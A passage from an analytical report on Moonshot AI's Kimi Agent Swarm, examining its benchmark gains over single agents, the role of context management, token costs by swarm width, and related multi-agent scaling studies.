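*AgentDiscover* (2026) compares one agent with four on a database transaction scheduling problem, with five runs for each setup. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and shared a record of the solutions they had tried. The four agents could test up to four times as many candidates in the same period, and they found good solutions in less time, though not at a lower cost. This task suits parallel work unusually well because each agent can propose a complete solution, so the agents' results don't have to be merged.

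The Chinese technology site Leiphone tested the later K2.6 model by having six agents build an imitation of Apple's macOS desktop in a web browser. Three agents handled the development and three reviewed the result. According to Leiphone's *Multi-Agent 实测*, published in July 2026, they produced a working version in 53 minutes, including the time spent recovering from several failed software installations. Leiphone didn't give the same job to a single agent, so the test doesn't show whether using six saved time.

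The review stage is a real example of uneven branches. Its three reviewers made 7, 32 and 23 tool calls, 62 in total. If every call took equally long, running the reviewers in parallel would have made the stage only 1.9 times faster, not three times, because it couldn't end until the reviewer with 32 calls had finished. The user's prompt also required planning, development, criticism and further development in that order, so the agents couldn't save time by doing all four at once.

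## How much accuracy the swarm adds

Moonshot AI reports that the swarm is more accurate than a single agent as well as faster. It compared Agent Swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three benchmarks, and the swarm won on all of them:

| Benchmark | Single K2.5 agent | Agent Swarm | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

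The largest gain, on BrowseComp, shrinks to 3.5 points when the single agent is allowed to clear its context and start again. Moonshot didn't publish a similar comparison for the other two tests.

### What the tests measure

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the open web, according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark scores. An invented example is "Which novelist once kept a lighthouse, won a regional prize in the 1980s and later taught at a particular school?" The answers are short and easy to check, and the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

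*WideSearch*, by contrast, is designed to measure work that is "more repetitive than cognitively complex" (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Each of its 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, requires a table of the same kinds of facts about every member of a group. A language model compares the table with a reference answer. *A-MapReduce* (2026), a study of this kind of search, lists separate scores for entries, rows and columns, along with a success rate that counts only perfect tables.

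Moonshot reports the score for entries, item-level F1. If a task requires $r$ entries and the system gives $g$ entries, of which $c$ are correct, the score is:

$$F_1=\frac{2c}{g+r}$$

Suppose a table needs 200 entries. The system fills in 180, 150 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and leaves 20 blank. It scores 300/380, or 78.9%, almost the same as the swarm's average.

Perfect tables are much rarer. Wong and colleagues tested more than ten systems in 2025. Most had success rates near 0%, and the best reached 5%. Even an agent that gets each entry right 99% of the time, independently, would complete a 200-entry table without an error only 13% of the time. Moonshot gives no success rate for the swarm, so the 79.0 score doesn't show how often a user could rely on a table without checking it.

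Moonshot itself wrote the third test, In-house Swarm Bench. It covers searching the open web, downloading large numbers of files, reading more than 100 documents, and writing texts of over 100,000 words. Moonshot hasn't published the tasks, how many there are, or how it scores them.

### Comparison with other models

Moonshot also compared the swarm with three rivals that were current in January 2026:

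| Benchmark | K2.5 Agent Swarm | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 78.4 | 37.0 | 65.8 | 77.9 |
| WideSearch | 79.0 | 76.2 | – | – |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 58.3 | 45.8 | – | – |

The swarm leads GPT-5.2 Pro on BrowseComp by half a point, or about six questions, which is too small to mean much. Its 41.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is based on Claude's score without context management, 37.0. Elsewhere in the same report, Moonshot gives Claude a score of 57.8 with context management, which cuts the lead to 20.6 points.

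Claude beat the single K2.5 agent on WideSearch and on Moonshot's own test. A swarm of Claude agents might therefore have beaten K2.5's swarm, but Moonshot didn't test one. GPT-5.2 has no WideSearch score because Moonshot couldn't get stable access to it and skipped some of the more expensive tests.

These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's published figures, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 93.3% on BrowseComp with several agents. In October 2026, Steel.dev's ranking for the benchmark put K2.5's swarm 24th. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, OpenAI's set-up of four parallel agents, was first with 92.2%; Steel.dev mentions Mythos 5's higher score only in a note. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro reached 92.1% later that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already scored 91.5% with one agent, 13 points more than K2.5's swarm. It is unclear which system leads on WideSearch.

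### How much of the BrowseComp gain comes from extra context

In the test where the single agent scored 60.6%, Moonshot counted a question as failed if the agent ran past its 256,000-token window. A swarm is less likely to run out of room because it spreads its reading over many contexts.

Moonshot also tested a single agent with discard-all, the most drastic way of clearing a full context:

| K2.5 set-up | BrowseComp score | Gain over the row above |
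|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no context management | 60.6 | – |
| Single agent with discard-all | 74.9 | 14.3 |
| Agent Swarm | 78.4 | 3.5 |

So a crude fix with no sub-agents achieves 80% of the swarm's gain, which means most of the gain doesn't require parallel work. Moonshot AI nevertheless uses the full 17.8 points as evidence that the swarm "converts computational parallelism into qualitative capability gains".

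The two methods may still succeed on different questions. Discard-all helps an agent that has gone down the wrong path, while a swarm can follow several paths at once and combine what it finds. Moonshot published only the totals, not the results for individual questions that would show how many both methods answer correctly.

Other models of the period gained about as much from managing their context. Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 20.8 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose by 16.2, from 51.4 to 67.6. K3, which has a longer window of a million tokens, gained only 0.8 points from context compaction. A swarm of K3 agents would therefore have far less to gain on BrowseComp from extra context alone.

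The swarm gained nearly three times as many points on BrowseComp as on WideSearch, which also suggests that dividing the work is not its main benefit. WideSearch tables divide naturally into separate searches, while many BrowseComp questions depend on a chain of clues, so we might expect dividing the work to help more on WideSearch. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two scores measure different things.

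#### Whether the remaining 3.5 points are real

If Moonshot used all 1,266 questions, 3.5 points is about 44 questions. Treating the two results as independent samples, with scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}\approx 1.7\text{ points}$$

That gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 6.8 points. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both systems answered the same questions. The swarm is probably better than discard-all, but its advantage could be very small.

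Later models make a small advantage more believable. These are BrowseComp scores from Steel.dev, with Moonshot's own for K2.5:

| Model | One agent | Several agents | Gain in points | Reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (discard-all, then swarm) | 74.9 | 78.4 | 3.5 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 4.2 | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 5.3 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7 | 86.6 | 1.9 | 12% |
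| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | 92.2 | 1.8 | 19% |

All three Claude models used context compaction when working alone, so it is fair to compare their single-agent scores with K2.5's score using discard-all. Parallel agents improved every model in the table by two to five points, so K2.5's gain of 3.5 points is ordinary for this kind of system. However, the developers chose which results to publish, and the table doesn't hold the number of tokens constant.

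A better way of managing context could also have narrowed the gap. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored 78.6% on BrowseComp with discard-all and 69.0% with a simpler method of folding its history, according to Steel.dev. That 9.6-point difference between two single-agent methods is far larger than K2.5's gain from moving from discard-all to a swarm. Moonshot gives K2.5's BrowseComp score with only one such method, discard-all, so nobody outside the company knows whether another would have worked better.

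### Moonshot's case for the swarm over discard-all

Moonshot AI can reasonably reply that the swarm beats discard-all on speed as well as accuracy. It reports higher accuracy with "substantially fewer critical steps". A user waiting for the answer would prefer the swarm even if the two were equally accurate.

Critical steps leave out much of the swarm's work, so Moonshot's comparison supports a claim about waiting time but doesn't show which method gets more right answers from the same amount of computing.

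A simple way to make discard-all faster would be to start all the attempts at the same time, which is possible because the agent keeps nothing from earlier attempts. Suppose an agent fills its context after 100 steps on each of its first two attempts and answers after 60 steps on the third. In sequence, that takes 260 steps. In parallel, the software would wait 100 steps for the first two attempts to fill their contexts, then use the third attempt's answer. The expected accuracy is the same, but some work is wasted when the first attempt would have been enough. This parallel version would be a harder test for the swarm than ordinary discard-all, and Moonshot doesn't report having tried it.

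### The gains on the other two tests

On WideSearch, Moonshot gave the single agent no context management. According to its release post, tasks that overflowed the context window "were directly counted as failed", so a table that was nearly finished at that point would presumably have scored zero.

Only a few such failures could account for the whole gain. If the single agent overflowed on 8% of the tasks, or 16 out of 200, and averaged 79.0 on the others, its overall score would be:

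$$0.92\times79.0=72.7$$

That equals the single agent's score. Moonshot doesn't say how many tasks overflowed, so the true share may be much lower. The tasks that overflow are also likely to be the biggest, and the swarm would probably score below its average on those too. Still, the calculation shows why we can't credit the 6.3 points to better division of work without knowing how many tasks overflowed.

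Discard-all would delete the finished rows, so a better comparison would let the single agent save each row to a file before clearing its context. The agent would then keep its results without using subagents.

The context limit matters even more on In-house Swarm Bench. A hundred documents of 5,000 tokens each total 500,000 tokens, about twice what K2.5 can hold. A text of 100,000 words would by itself fill roughly half the window. If Moonshot applied its usual rule of counting a context overflow as a failure, a single agent that read every document in full would fail.

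Moonshot says the tasks in this test are "explicitly designed to reward parallel decomposition", and the four areas closely match the uses it recommends for the product. Two of them, working through long documents and downloading many files, also resemble the tasks on which it trained the orchestrator. The 16.7-point gain is useful evidence that the swarm helps with the jobs it was built for, but it doesn't measure how much a swarm would help with a typical request.

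Moonshot calls the gains "most pronounced" on its in-house test. This is true in relative terms, since the score rose by 40% there and by 29% on BrowseComp, but in absolute terms the gain on BrowseComp is about a point larger.

### Budgets, runs and instructions

Moonshot set different limits for each test and didn't run them all the same number of times:

| Benchmark | Orchestrator's step limit | Step limit for each sub-agent | Runs |
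|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15 | 100 | 1 |
| WideSearch | 100 | 100 | Average of 4 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 100 | 50 | Apparently 1 |

Moonshot AI says it averaged WideSearch scores over four runs because search rankings and web pages change. BrowseComp agents search the same changing web, but Moonshot ran that test only once. It also didn't publish the spread of the four WideSearch results, which would show how much scores vary between runs.

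The biggest weakness in the comparison is that the technical report gives no step limit for the single agent on these tests and no token counts for either system. Ten sub-agents on a BrowseComp question could take up to 1,000 steps between them and fill ten context windows, while a single agent without context management has only one window.

Extra attempts can raise accuracy even without coordination. If an agent finds the answer in half of its attempts and recognises it when it does, three independent attempts will find it 87.5% of the time. To isolate the benefit of coordination, Moonshot would need to give the swarm and the single agent the same total number of tokens. The single agent could use its tokens for more restarts, or for several attempts followed by a vote.

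Moonshot also gave the two systems different instructions. It told the single agent that the problem was "Very Difficult" and asked it to favour reliable sources and confirm anything uncertain by searching. The orchestrator's instructions are shorter and put more emphasis on speed. If this difference affected the results, it probably helped the single agent, so it doesn't explain the swarm's lead, but it means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more agents. Moonshot also didn't test an untrained orchestrator, so the scores don't show how much of the lead came from PARL and how much from having sub-agents at all.

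### The unexplained figures on the help pages

Moonshot AI's help pages give very different BrowseComp accuracy figures from the technical report. On the longest page, Moonshot AI says that accuracy rose from 15.9% with a single agent to 33.3% with the swarm, which needed about 40% fewer critical steps. In the technical report, K2.5 scores 60.6% alone, 74.9% with discard-all and 78.4% as a swarm.

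The page doesn't specify which model produced these results, which questions it answered or how many steps it could take. It compares the number of critical steps with a "baseline context management solution", but compares the accuracy only with "a single agent", so it is unclear whether the agent that scored 15.9% had any context management. The page lists Moonshot's original announcement of Agent Swarm among its sources, but that announcement contains neither percentage.

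The same numbers appear in Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* and in the later version of that page, which says that K3 now powers the swarm. They can't be ordinary results for K3, which scores over 90% on BrowseComp without a swarm. Moonshot seems to have copied them from one version to the next.

These figures may come from an early experiment with an older model. Wizwand's *Information-seeking on BrowseComp*, another collection of scores, lists 14.1% for Kimi K2 Instruct, a predecessor of K2.5, when it could search and open pages. That is close to 15.9%, but a very hard selection of questions or a tight limit on steps could also have produced that score. If the figures describe an older model, the swarm more than doubled the accuracy of a weak agent, a much larger relative gain than K2.5 achieved. Without the test settings, the figures can't be used to estimate what the swarm adds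 to K2.5 or any later model.

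## How many sub-agents are useful, and what they cost

In April 2026, Moonshot AI raised the maximum size of a swarm from 100 sub-agents to 300. The extra sub-agents are useful only if they have separate work to do and the orchestrator can use their reports. Their work also has to be worth the tokens that each new context uses.

### What limits the width of a swarm

A task has a limited number of independent parts. A request for facts about 40 companies divides easily among 40 sub-agents. A forty-first would have to share the research on one company or check another sub-agent's work. That can help if a company is unusually hard to research or the facts are unreliable, but the gain is much smaller than from giving each company its own sub-agent.

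The orchestrator also has to read the reports. If every sub-agent returns one, the reports have to share a single context window, so a wider swarm leaves less room for each:

| | K2.5 | K2.6 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of sub-agents | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Maximum number of steps | 1,500 | 4,000 | About 4,000 |
| Average steps per sub-agent at both limits | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Context window, in tokens | 256,000 | 256,000 | 1 million |
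| Most tokens per report, on average | 2,560 | 850 | 3,300 |
| Advertised maximum speed-up | 4.5-fold | 4.5-fold | 4.5-fold |

The actual space for each report is smaller because the context window also holds the orchestrator's instructions, assignments and reasoning. K2.6 tripled the maximum number of reports but kept the same window size, so the space for each fell by two-thirds. K3's longer window more than made up for this. Sub-agents can save details in files, but any file the orchestrator opens still takes up space in its window.

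The main agent also needs steps to check its sub-agents' reports. Moonshot AI says on its K2.6 help page that the main agent oversees 15 steps in a run of up to 4,000. To launch 300 sub-agents in 15 steps, it would have to start an average of at least 20 per step, and at 20 per step it would have no steps left to follow up on doubtful reports.

### Whether K2.6 gained from a wider swarm

Moonshot AI describes the K2.6 swarm as a "qualitative leap" and reports a BrowseComp score of 86.3%, up from 78.4% for the K2.5 swarm. But a single agent improved by slightly more:

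| BrowseComp set-up | K2.5 | K2.6 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with discard-all | 74.9 | 83.2 | 8.3 |
| Agent Swarm | 78.4 | 86.3 | 7.9 |
| Swarm's lead | 3.5 | 3.1 | −0.4 |

The single agent had no sub-agents in either test, so its gain must come from a better model or better tools. The same improvements would explain the swarm's gain even if the 200 extra sub-agents contributed nothing. The swarm's advantage, as a share of the questions the single agent got wrong, grew slightly, from 14% to 18%, but the difference is too small to attribute to the extra sub-agents.

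BrowseComp is also a poor test of a 300-agent swarm, since most of its questions have one short answer. WideSearch would be better because it has the kind of task that suits a swarm best, but Moonshot's K2.6 results include only a single-agent score for it. That score, 80.8%, came three months after the K2.5 swarm launched and is 1.8 points higher than the swarm's. The newer model isn't the only reason for the higher score, because the K2.6 agent also used simple context management, hiding old tool results when its context filled up, which the single K2.5 agent couldn't do.

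To measure how much more sub-agents help, Moonshot would have to run K2.6 on the same tasks with different limits, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300. It hasn't published such a test. Its demonstrations often use far fewer sub-agents than the maximum. In one, K2.6 used 100 to find 100 suitable jobs in California and write a customised résumé for each. In another, K3 analysed 391 gravitational-wave events with "20+" sub-agents at once, so each would have covered up to about 20 events.

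### Whether a million-token window makes splitting unnecessary

Moonshot AI released K3 on 16 July 2026, and users can now select a K3 Swarm option in the app. The company says the new model improves large-scale search and batch processing but gives no test results. The limit of 300 sub-agents hasn't changed.

K3's context window weakens one of the main arguments for a swarm. A single K3 agent using its full context window beat the K2.6 swarm on BrowseComp by 4.1 points, though K3 is also a stronger model. Moonshot AI lists no swarm score on K3's model card, so there is no direct measure of how much sub-agents improve K3's performance.

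Splitting the context can also separate facts that belong together. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a test in which team members who each hold different facts have to choose a landing site for a jet. K3.1 Pro used its own information about crosswinds to rule out one site. It then accepted a teammate's recommendation of another without asking what that site's crew had reported, and the jet went to a flooded runway. K3.1 Pro failed all six runs. When it had all the facts itself, it chose a different site.

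In that test, K3.1 Pro could at least send questions to the other agents. Sub-agents in the published K2.5 design can't, so an orchestrator that splits related facts among them has to recombine those facts itself. This is a good reason to keep a task in one context when it fits.

Sharding is still useful for jobs that involve more than a million tokens. But the case for K3 Swarm depends more on speed and very large jobs than the case for K2.5's swarm did.

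K3 may also make vague assignments riskier. Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when a request is ambiguous.

### K3.1 Pro and Hosted Agents

In October, Moonshot followed K3 with K3.1 Pro, highlighting its progress in coding, 3D modelling and financial research. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports large gains on work that requires many actions in a row. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, the score rose from 13% to 67%. These improvements in what one agent can do could make each sub-agent better, but they also raise the standard that a swarm has to beat.

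Moonshot published the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The weights alone don't give a developer a working swarm. Bhabra points out in *The swarm that designs itself* that, for the earlier models, the software that launches sub-agents, separates their contexts and collects their results is part of Moonshot's hosted product.

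On 5 November, Moonshot began offering businesses software of this general kind as a cloud service called Kimi Hosted Agents. Caijing's *月之暗面：KimiHostedAgents正式发布* (2026) reports that the service runs agents around the clock and supports long tasks and cooperation between agents. Customers don't have to build or maintain the surrounding software. The announcement doesn't mention Agent Swarm or a maximum number of agents, so it isn't evidence that Moonshot has enlarged the swarm.

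### What users pay

Moonshot charges users of the app in credits. For K2.6, it said a swarm task used "roughly several times" as many credits as a normal agent task, depending on difficulty and the number of sub-agents. For K3, it says only that swarm tasks use "significantly more". Moonshot hasn't published token totals for swarm runs, so users can't work out how much each extra sub-agent adds.

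Prices for developers give a rough idea of how the cost of a token has changed. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists the prices for K2.5. Moonshot gives those for K3, and Franzen those for K3.1 Pro:

| Price per million tokens | K2.5 | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.60 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Cached input | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| Output | $3.00 | $15.00 | $10.00 |

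Cached input is text the server has recently processed and can reuse, such as an agent's earlier history. At these prices, a run with the same number of tokens would cost three to five times as much on K3 as on K2.5, partly because K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token and K2.5 uses 32 billion.

### One long history or many short ones

A swarm can use either more or fewer tokens than a single agent. An agent's model has to take in the whole history again at every step, so the cost of a long run grows much faster than the number of steps. If each of $n$ steps adds $d$ tokens, a single agent reads $nd$ new tokens and rereads:

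$$\frac{d\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

Suppose a task takes 200 steps, each of which adds 4,000 tokens. The agent reads 800,000 new tokens, which fit in K3's window, but it rereads 79.6 million. If $m$ sub-agents share the steps equally, they reread only:

$$\frac{d\,n}{2}\left(\frac{n}{m}-1\right)$$

With 20 sub-agents, this is 3.6 million tokens. But each sub-agent also adds work that a single agent wouldn't need. It has to read its assignment and perhaps background pages that others have opened too, and the orchestrator has to read its report. Suppose this adds 40,000 tokens per sub-agent, all at the price of new input. The table shows the cost at K3's prices, including $2.40 for the 800,000 new tokens:

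| Set-up | Steps per agent | Reread tokens | Extra tokens | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 200 | 79.6 million | 0 | $26.28 |
| 5 sub-agents | 40 | 15.6 million | 0.2 million | $7.68 |
| 20 sub-agents | 10 | 3.6 million | 0.8 million | **$5.88** |
| 50 sub-agents | 4 | 1.2 million | 2.0 million | $8.76 |
| 100 sub-agents | 2 | 0.4 million | 4.0 million | $14.52 |
| 200 sub-agents | 1 | 0 | 8.0 million | $26.40 |

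The first few sub-agents save a lot of money by keeping histories short, which reduces rereading. After that, little rereading is left to cut, and each new sub-agent costs more than it saves. With 200 sub-agents, the swarm costs as much as the single agent.

If cached input costs a fraction $c$ of the price of new input, and each sub-agent adds $F$ extra tokens, the cheapest width is about:

$$m^*=n\sqrt{\frac{c\,d}{2F}}$$

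For K3, $c$ is 0.1, so the cheapest swarm in the example has about 14 sub-agents. Without the discount for cached input, it would have about 45. K3.1 Pro costs a third less than K3, but the ratio between its two input prices is the same, so its cheapest swarm also has about 14. This number depends heavily on the extra work per sub-agent, and doubles to 28 if each one adds 10,000 tokens instead of 40,000.

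A single agent is cheaper for short tasks. If the job takes 20 steps, one agent costs about $0.47, while 20 sub-agents with one step each cost $2.64. The user might still choose the swarm to save time.

The estimate leaves out output tokens and assumes that the server can reuse all of the earlier history. It also compares the swarm with a wasteful single agent that never compacts its history. If that agent compacted its history at 300,000 tokens, as K3 did on BrowseComp, the 200-step task would cost about $10.50, plus the cost of the summaries. The single agent would then cost less than twice as much as the 20-agent swarm, instead of more than four times as much. An agent that did the 20 subtasks one after another, each in a fresh context, could save almost as much as the swarm, because most of the saving comes from short histories. Running the subtasks in parallel mainly saves time.

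### A vendor's comparison

Bhabra reports a much larger saving from a real task. He works for Doubleword, a company that sells access to language models and has an interest in promoting jobs with hundreds of model calls. Doubleword built its own open-source version of the swarm, using the same two delegation tools but without PARL training. It compared the swarm with a single agent on a security audit of 512 files of the company's code, 2.4 million tokens in all:

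| | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus | Kimi K2.6 |
| Tokens | About 300 million, projected | 5.6 million, measured |
| Cost | About $300, projected | About $6.70 |

The single agent never finished the audit, so Bhabra projected the rest of its token use. It had used 27.7 million tokens after covering about 7% of the code, and 95% of those tokens were history it had already read. Scaling up from 7% would give almost 400 million tokens, so Bhabra must have made some other adjustment, which he doesn't explain.

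The large amount of rereading is believable and fits the calculation above. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a swarm, because the two runs used different models and methods. Bhabra also doesn't give the share of the code that the swarm's agents read, or compare the security flaws that the two systems found, so the comparison doesn't show whether the cheaper audit missed serious flaws. A fairer test would have one K2.6 agent go through the code in small batches and clear its context after each.

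Moonshot charges users several times as many credits for a swarm as for a normal agent, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Doubleword's result. Doubleword compared two ways of doing one enormous job, while Moonshot compares swarm tasks with normal tasks, which probably involve much less work. Anthropic's figure of about 15 times as many tokens for its multi-agent system as for a chat also compares different amounts of work.

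### A controlled study of extra agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several agents do better than one on the same computing budget. It ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools and instructions. A single agent could take more steps to make up for working alone.

They compared it with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and the software joined their answers together without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directed the others over several rounds. Decentralised agents debated with each other, and a hybrid team combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion. Agent Swarm is closest to the centralised team, which had these results:

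| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent's score | Relative change with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

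Financial analysis divides well among agents, since one can read a company's regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations. The work is harder to divide in PlanCraft, where agents make items in Minecraft. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the item in three steps. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although both were easy to see, and only the third agent did anything necessary. All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, by 39% to 70%.

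On web research, the task most relevant to Moonshot's claims, a centralised team did no better than a single agent, and a decentralised team scored 9.2% higher. This fits the small gain K2.5's swarm had over a single agent on BrowseComp once the single agent could clear its context. Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, adding agents lowered the score by 0.3%.

#### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents tend not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two software tests, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than this match suggests. The threshold depends on an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks.

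The rule also doesn't hold for systems that get extra computing power. K2.6 alone scored 83.2% on BrowseComp, far above the threshold, and its swarm still gained 3.1 points. A user willing to pay for more tokens may benefit from a swarm even when dividing a fixed budget among agents would make the result worse.

#### How far the results apply to Agent Swarm

The teams in the study had very small budgets, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, or 1,200 per agent in a team of four. The researchers conclude that in teams larger than three or four, each agent has too little left for its own work. This limit doesn't apply to Agent Swarm, which gives each sub-agent its own window of at least 256,000 tokens.

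The amount of communication may differ too. Kim and colleagues found that turns grew faster than the number of agents. A centralised team averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Some of their teams held debates, in which every new agent adds messages for all the others. K2.5's sub-agents each send one report, so the number of messages should grow only in proportion to the size of the swarm. The orchestrators in the study also had no special training in delegation, and a trained one might avoid the pointless division in the Minecraft example.

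### Where more agents stop helping

Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance was best at seven and then fell. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, a centralised team gained little beyond five. Nobody has published a similar test with 100 or 300 of Moonshot's sub-agents.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (late 2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. However, the user pays for the whole team's tokens, and that total kept rising as more agents were added. Eight is therefore roughly the size beyond which coordination increases each agent's token use, but it isn't necessarily the cheapest team size.

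*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) describes a physics search in which agents built on each other's findings. The researchers tried swarms of different sizes on two theoretical models of a quantum material:

| Number of agents | Best result, first model | Best result, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.06 | 16.29 |
| 18 | 10.56 | 15.62 |
| 48 | 10.76 | 16.05 |

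Going from five agents to 18 helped a lot on the first problem and not at all on the second. Going from 18 to 48 made little difference to either. Small differences could be due to chance, and these agents shared their discoveries during the search, which K2.5's sub-agents can't do. Even so, the most useful number depends on the problem, and it can be far below the number the software allows.

### Claw Groups and mixed teams

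Claw Groups, a preview feature released with K2.6, lets users add agents that differ from each other instead of more copies of one model. Each agent can have its own tools, skills and stored memory, and K2.6 assigns tasks to agents based on their skills.

This could make better use of a small team. One agent might have access to a company's private files while another runs on a laptop with video-editing software. Launching more copies of K2.6 without those files or tools couldn't replace either agent. Users could also save money by giving easy jobs to cheaper models.

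Mixing strong and weak models can lower performance. In a preliminary web research test by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Strong sub-agents also mattered more than a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents beat an all-strong team, 42% to 32%. If this holds for Moonshot's models, using cheaper sub-agents would be a poor way to save money on difficult research. Moonshot hasn't published a comparison of Claw Groups with an ordinary swarm.

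## Trained and prompted orchestrators compared

Developers can build a swarm without PARL by giving a capable model one tool for creating sub-agents, another for assigning work, and a prompt that explains when to use them. It is unclear whether an orchestrator trained with PARL delegates better than a prompted one.

Moonshot's results don't show how much PARL improves on prompting alone, because the company didn't test an untrained orchestrator. That would require running a checkpoint from before PARL with the same tools, sub-agents and step limits, once with the standard prompt and once with careful instructions about delegation. If the checkpoint with delegation instructions came close to the swarm's 78.4% on BrowseComp, PARL would have added little on that benchmark.

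### The case for prompting

In June 2025, seven months before K2.5, Anthropic described a system of this kind, the Research feature of its Claude assistant, which is built from general-purpose Claude models and steered by written prompts. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* explains that a lead agent analyses the request, plans a strategy and launches several sub-agents to search in parallel. In the passage that Willison quotes, the sub-agents work in their own context windows and condense their findings for the lead agent, which Moonshot later called context sharding.

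The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* describes a system that usually runs three to five sub-agents and adds citations in a separate stage. The system did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test and cut research time on complex questions by 90%. The 90.2% seems to be a relative gain, which would raise a score of 40 to 76. K2.5's swarm raised its BrowseComp score by 29% in relative terms, but the tests and models are too different for this to show that prompting works better.

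Anthropic's result shows that a model can delegate usefully without PARL, but much of the gain may have come from using more tokens. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so a single agent with the same number of tokens might have closed part of the gap.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* said that the models of 2025 were "not yet great at coordinating and delegating to other agents" in real time. It also described most coding as a poor fit for multi-agent systems because less of it can run in parallel. By May 2026, however, Zhang could cite an Anthropic account of sixteen Claude agents building a C compiler together.

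### The case for training

A prompt can instruct an orchestrator to delegate only independent tasks, but the model still has to recognise which tasks are independent. A model trained mostly to work alone may default to searching one item at a time, or divide the task badly. Training it as an orchestrator lets it try different ways of dividing thousands of tasks and reinforces the ones that work.

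The WideSeek-R1 experiments are the fairest published comparison of trained and untrained teams, because both teams used the same small model and structure. The trained team did better. In the LEAD-RL experiments, by contrast, training only the orchestrator lowered accuracy. The starting model had already learned from example runs, which may have left less room for easy improvement. A model as large as K2.5 may also be better at delegating than a small one before any special training, and nobody has published a like-for-like comparison at that size.

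Training could also teach an orchestrator when not to delegate. *E³-Orch* describes a direct way to do this while also keeping the agents that carry out the work frozen. The method tries several decisions from the same point in a run and compares the results. For example, once the orchestrator has a list of 40 companies, it might continue alone in one branch and hand the companies to sub-agents in another. PARL compares complete attempts, which usually differ in many ways besides that one decision.

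An orchestrator also has to decide whether the reports it has received are good enough to stop or whether to send out another group of subagents. Zhang found no reinforcement learning method aimed explicitly at this decision in 84 papers and other sources collected up to May 2026. An orchestrator could learn to make it indirectly through PARL, because the final score depends on when the orchestrator stops.

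### SwarmBench

SwarmBench, from August 2026, is the broadest public test of models as orchestrators. Gao and colleagues define an agent swarm by three properties. One orchestrator plans the task, creates sub-agents and combines their results; it chooses the sub-agents during the run; and they can work in parallel. In symbols, a swarm's run on task $x$ is:

$$S(x)=(o,\,\mathcal{H},\,\Pi_o,\,\Pi_h,\,\mathcal{U},\,B)$$

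Here $o$ is the orchestrator, $\mathcal{H}$ the set of available sub-agent configurations, $\mathcal{U}$ the tools and environments, and $B$ the budget. $\Pi_o$ and $\Pi_h$ are the orchestrator's and sub-agents' policies for choosing actions. A controlled test of PARL would change only $\Pi_o$. SwarmBench gives every orchestrator the same software and the same six sub-agent models, but it changes the whole orchestrator model, not just its training.

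The benchmark has eight tasks with 50 examples each. K2.5 scored as follows, with GPT-5.4, the overall winner, for comparison:

| Task | Work to be done | K2.5 | GPT-5.4 | K2.5's rank out of ten |
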